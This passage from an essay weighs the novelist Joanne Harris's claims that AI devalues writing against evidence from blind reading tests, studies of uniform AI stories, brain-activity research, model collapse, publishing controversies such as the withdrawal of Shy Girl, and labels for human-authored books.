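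Some authors also gain from AI. In *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, Stan argues that AI can offer aspiring novelists editorial advice that they have long struggled to get. No editor loses work when a beginner who could never have paid for one asks a chatbot for notes. Stan's argument is a fair answer to Harris's prediction about privilege, because cheap help matters most to writers without money or contacts. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors in which 45% were already using AI to assist with their work.

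But an advantage is worth less when everyone has it. If every author in the invented Kindle Unlimited example used AI to publish twice as many books, and subscribers had no more time to read, each author would earn the same as before from twice as many titles. An author who refused to use AI would depend on readers' loyalty to maintain their income.

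## Whether machine-written text devalues human writing

Income measures the value of writing only in the sense of the price that a book or a day's work fetches. Value can also mean the esteem people give to writing as a skill, or the worth of a particular work as communication between its author and a reader. These kinds of value can differ. A second-hand copy of *Middlemarch* costs a pound or two, but the low price doesn't harm George Eliot's reputation.

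When Harris's father died in 2024, she secretly kept his diaries, as she describes in *On stories, grief, and memory, and spinning sadness into gold…*, a post about her novel *Sleepers in the Snow*. As his dementia worsened, he had written a few lines a day about the weather, a hot drink or his mislaid glasses. The diaries were valuable to her, though no publisher would have paid for them. A chatbot could produce a thousand similar entries, but they would mean nothing to her because her father didn't write them.

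Harris's remarks about cheap AI work and outsourced jobs are about price. She is concerned with esteem when she complains that AI spreads the idea that art needs only "the right series of commands", and that it is killing the concept of the professional artist. Many novelists share that fear, and 51% of those in the University of Cambridge survey thought AI likely to replace their work entirely. Her main argument, that art shares lived experience, is about communication, as is her claim that AI erases minority voices. Her prediction that readers will lower their standards involves both esteem and communication, since people who no longer notice good writing won't admire it or look for it.

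### Lived experience and enjoyment

The main argument is that people value art because it lets one person share experience with another, and that a machine has no experience to share. If both claims are true, even a very good machine-written novel lacks what makes novels worth reading.

The second premise is easier to defend. Coffey told Harris that she had enjoyed *Vianne* partly because Harris could actually go to Marseille and eat a bouillabaisse. No chatbot can do that. But novelists also write about things that never happened to them, and Harris praises the ability "to imagine outside our experience". So "lived experience" has to mean what a person draws on when inventing, rather than a record of events.

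The first premise is harder to defend. In *We’ve already given up on novels*, the novelist Shriver (2026) asks whether it matters that "an insentient machine spits out fiction" if readers still find it entertaining. She points out that most genres follow formulas and that people have always published plenty of bad books. Harris's essay partly answers this by arguing that too many people have suffered for their art for entertainment to be its main purpose. But that explains why people make art, and a reader need not share the writer's motive.

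Shriver's view is closer to Harris's than the question suggests. Shriver argues that fiction lets readers inhabit a character's thinking and may express the experience of being human better than film does. The remaining disagreement is over whether a real person has to be behind that thinking. A memoir or a father's diary obviously needs one, but many people reading a detective story on a train may not care.

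Some people ask machines for stories. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of this, and some of them kept requesting versions of the same story. These conversations are therefore poor evidence about readers in general, but they count against Harris's flat statement that "We don’t want to communicate with machines".

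### What readers choose in blind tests

Harris also said in the interview that AI work "won't be better". Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a similar claim in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

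The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. On quality, their odds of choosing the AI passage were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. The other readers already leaned towards the AI on quality, but not on how well it matched the author's style.

The researchers then further trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This reversed the trained readers' preference. Their estimated chance of choosing the AI passage rose to 58% for quality and 74% for style, and the general readers' rose to 70% and 80%. The researchers also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. GPT-4o is now an old model, so repeating the experiment with a newer one would probably produce a stronger preference for the AI passages.

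Harris's remark about quality therefore looks wrong for short passages. The result also undermines her explanation of why people will struggle to tell the difference. She attributes the difficulty to AI having weakened their minds, but in the experiment the same trained readers changed their preference after the researchers improved the model.

A 450-word passage can't test whether a plot holds together for 400 pages. The experiment also leaves out most of what Harris cares about. A writer who imitates Han Kang to order is not sharing much of their own life, so the human passages had less of the quality she says machines lack.

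The result supports her complaint about copying, since the improvement came from training the model on the authors' own books. The median cost of the extra training plus 100,000 words of raw text was $81, while the human writers would have earned $25,000 for that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning the output into a publishable novel.

### Whether AI is a tool

Harris accepts that the printing press, the word processor and the record player were tools, because they brought literacy, art and music to more people. She argues that AI is different because it takes creators' work and replaces the creators.

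Earlier inventions also put people out of work, including scribes after the printing press and cinema musicians after recorded sound. AI differs from the press in that a printer still needed an author for each new book, whereas a company can train a model on existing authors' work and then generate new books without those authors.

Stan's point about editorial help is a good reply to the claim about replacement, because a novelist who asks a chatbot for notes on a chapter is using it as a tool and still has to write the chapter. But it doesn't address the complaint about taking writers' work, since a company can make a useful tool out of books it had no permission to use.

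The Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk called AI an "asset of incredible proportions" for writers and said she had asked it what songs her characters might listen to, according to *Why Olga Tokarczuk Is Wrong About AI* (Charman, 2026). She later explained that she used it for faster preliminary research and did not write her forthcoming book with it. Charman replies that this makes it unclear what Tokarczuk means by "writing", and that a technology which devalues human labour is unlikely to bring writers fairer pay. Charman has a point about the unclear boundary between research and writing, since choosing a character's favourite song is a small creative decision. The point about pay could be right even if AI made Tokarczuk's novel better.

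Harris also argues that there is "nothing creative" about AI because it only picks the most likely next item. But later training on ratings and checkable tasks changes which items are likely. In December 2026 an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, by building a counterexample. Proof-checking programs accepted a formal version of the argument (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

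Picking likely fragments can lead to something new. But success in mathematics is weak evidence of originality in fiction, because there is no check for a novel comparable to a computer checking a proof.

### Uniform stories and minority voices

Harris has better evidence for her claim that AI makes writing uniform. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction to compare the human stories posted there with stories by ten models, including some of the best available in early 2026. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by an AI model and the choice was between a human story and one by a different model, human judges picked the AI story 91% of the time.

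That figure comes from only 28 comparisons, but a much larger automated test gave a similar result. AI stories were closer to a human story than to another AI story in just 9% to 17% of cases. It made little difference to tell the models to avoid familiar ideas or to raise their "temperature", a setting that makes them choose unlikely words more often.

The best models could write a story close to an individual human one, but their stories did not vary as much as human stories do. A reader could therefore prefer the AI passage in every blind test and still be bored after reading many AI-generated novels.

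Editing the style doesn't remove the similarity. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with those of five models on 10,272 prompts, and the models' narrative choices were still easy to distinguish from the human ones after such editing. The problem extends beyond English. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models produce very similar plots, and that a common pattern is for a hero to set out, defeat an enemy and triumph. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that later training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles, which may partly explain the similarity.

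The effect on AI-assisted writing is smaller. *What the Studies Say About How AI Affects Your Brain* (Alberto, 2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 300 participants. Help from AI made stories more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but also about 5% more similar to one another. This supports both Stan and Harris, because individual stories improved but the collection became less varied.

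How much people rely on AI also matters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which heavy users' essays clustered together and the users felt the essays were less in their own voice. People who only asked for advice wrote essays much closer to unaided ones. But *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which AI made texts more formal and removed much of the first-person expression even when asked only to correct grammar. The "Human Authored" scheme permits AI grammar checks, so a book carrying its logo could still have lost a little of its author's voice.

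Harris also argues that voices from other cultures and social classes will disappear, because companies train AI largely on the writing of "a white, moneyed, privileged majority". She gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. A model has fewer examples of uncommon ways of telling a story, and *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) lists a study of cultural stereotyping in stories by a version of GPT-4o. But stereotyped stories would make these voices disappear only if they took readers or contracts away from minority authors, which the studies of uniformity did not measure. An author with an unusual voice might even stand out more if competing books all sound alike.

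### AI, alcohol and readers' standards

Harris's prediction about falling standards relies partly on her claim that regular AI use inhibits the brain as much as alcohol abuse. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the best-known study in this area, by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, remembered their essays worst and felt the least ownership of them.

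The study did not compare any of this with alcohol, and its results are less solid than the publicity suggested. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the study needed about 159 participants, and adds that weaker brain connections could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Only 18 people took part in the last session, when ChatGPT users had to write unaided. The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that they were also rewriting essays on familiar topics. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that it made sense for brains to work less hard with ChatGPT, since it is supposed to help.

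Alberto's survey of more than 30 studies found no brain imaging of people who had used AI for months or years. The only brain-scanning study of children in the survey was small and looked at six- and seven-year-olds, so it doesn't support Harris's remark about teenagers. The nearest match for the alcohol comparison is Seddon's *Watching short form content damages the brain five times worse than alcohol* (2025), which is about short videos.

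A more modest claim would have good support. Alberto describes a trial with about 1,000 high school students in which those who practised maths with ordinary ChatGPT scored 17% lower in a later exam without it. A version designed to guide their reasoning largely prevented the loss. Carnegie Mellon University reports a similar experiment in which people who asked AI for direct answers then did worse on their own, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

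These experiments studied people who let AI do a task for them, whereas someone who reads an AI-generated novel still has to do the reading. Standards could fall simply because readers get used to whatever is cheap and plentiful. Harris can make that argument without the brain research, which doesn't test it.

### Training on machine output

Harris predicts decay in the interview and improvement in the essay, and both predictions depend on how much human writing goes into training. Leslie explains in *Why AI will never supplant human novelists* that each imitation loses something, so somebody has to keep supplying new material.

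Models trained only on machine-written novels can lose rare forms of writing by chance. Suppose one novel in 1,000 has a narrator who speaks in dialect, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. A company generates 1,000 novels with it and trains the next model on those alone. The chance that none of them has a dialect narrator is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the new model has no example to learn from, and later models can't recover the form from its output. If the company keeps the original human novels in the training data, every later model can still learn from them.

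This matches the experiments on model collapse. The decay Harris describes in the interview is unlikely because companies can keep human writing in the training data. A gradual loss of rare kinds of writing is a more realistic worry, which partly supports her fear about minority voices.

If companies need human writing, they may have to pay for it. Charman reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Shriver, who found 11 of her titles on the list, expected about $3,000 for each before costs. The money compensates authors for past copying and won't support anyone while they write their next novel.

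### *Shy Girl* and labels for human writing

Blind tests can't measure whether readers care who wrote a book, and Hachette's withdrawal of *Shy Girl* in 2026 looks like better evidence. The publisher had bought Mia Ballard's self-published horror novel and released it in the UK. Readers complained online that the prose seemed machine-made, and the AI detector Pangram then estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated. Hachette dropped the UK edition and cancelled the American one. According to shado's *A machine-shaped author*, Ballard denies using AI personally and says an editor she had hired did.

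Other readers had loved the book and believed that a person wrote it, and it had 3.5 stars on Goodreads. But the case doesn't make clear whether readers objected to the book's origin or its quality. The suspicious readers had noticed repetitive prose, so some of them may just have disliked the writing. The decision to withdraw the book was also Hachette's, and a publisher may fear for its reputation even if most customers don't mind.

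Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Les Éditions du Boréal dropped Thelyson Orelien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the data attached to some of his files. Boréal said it could not establish exactly how AI had been used. A prize had already recognised the quality of Orelien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, but the publisher still considered the book's origin important enough to end the relationship.

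Suspicion of AI use can also hurt people who wrote every word themselves. An agent reportedly dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel *Wild Horse Country*, but she denies using AI and says she has drafts and handwritten notes to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. The literary world also disagrees about whether machine-written novels deserve prizes. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs criticises a French prize that plans to celebrate them.

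The most direct evidence about readers comes from *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), in which 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories, both written by Claude. Some participants saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's and the rest saw no author. Claude's name didn't reliably reduce enjoyment. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's, a difference small enough to be chance. But participants typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it carried the human name and six minutes when it carried Claude's.

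This suggests that readers' esteem for a writer is more easily damaged than their enjoyment of the text. However, the experiment was too small to detect a slight penalty for AI, and reading a free 200-word story takes little commitment. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, so readers were more divided than the average shows.

People can still admire human skill when machines compete with it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still admire strong human players. But readers, unlike chess spectators, can't see who is doing the work. They have only the finished book and the name on its cover. Labels for human writing are meant to tell them whether a person wrote it.

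The novelist Sarah Hall had a "Human-Written" mark put on the front of her novel *Helm*. In Literary Hub, Hall compares it to the marks that stonemasons carved on bridges in Cumbria, where she grew up, and says the book took decades. She expects buyers to have to choose between human fiction and cheaper automated stories. In Kate's Newsletter, the novelist Kate Pullinger calls the "Human Authored" scheme "decent but flawed" because search engines and ordinary writing software now have AI built in.

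Hall's publishers agreed to the mark, so they evidently thought it wouldn't hurt the book, but this doesn't show whether readers will pay extra for it. A bookseller could test that by selling the same novel with and without the mark, and raising the price of the marked copies until people stopped choosing them.
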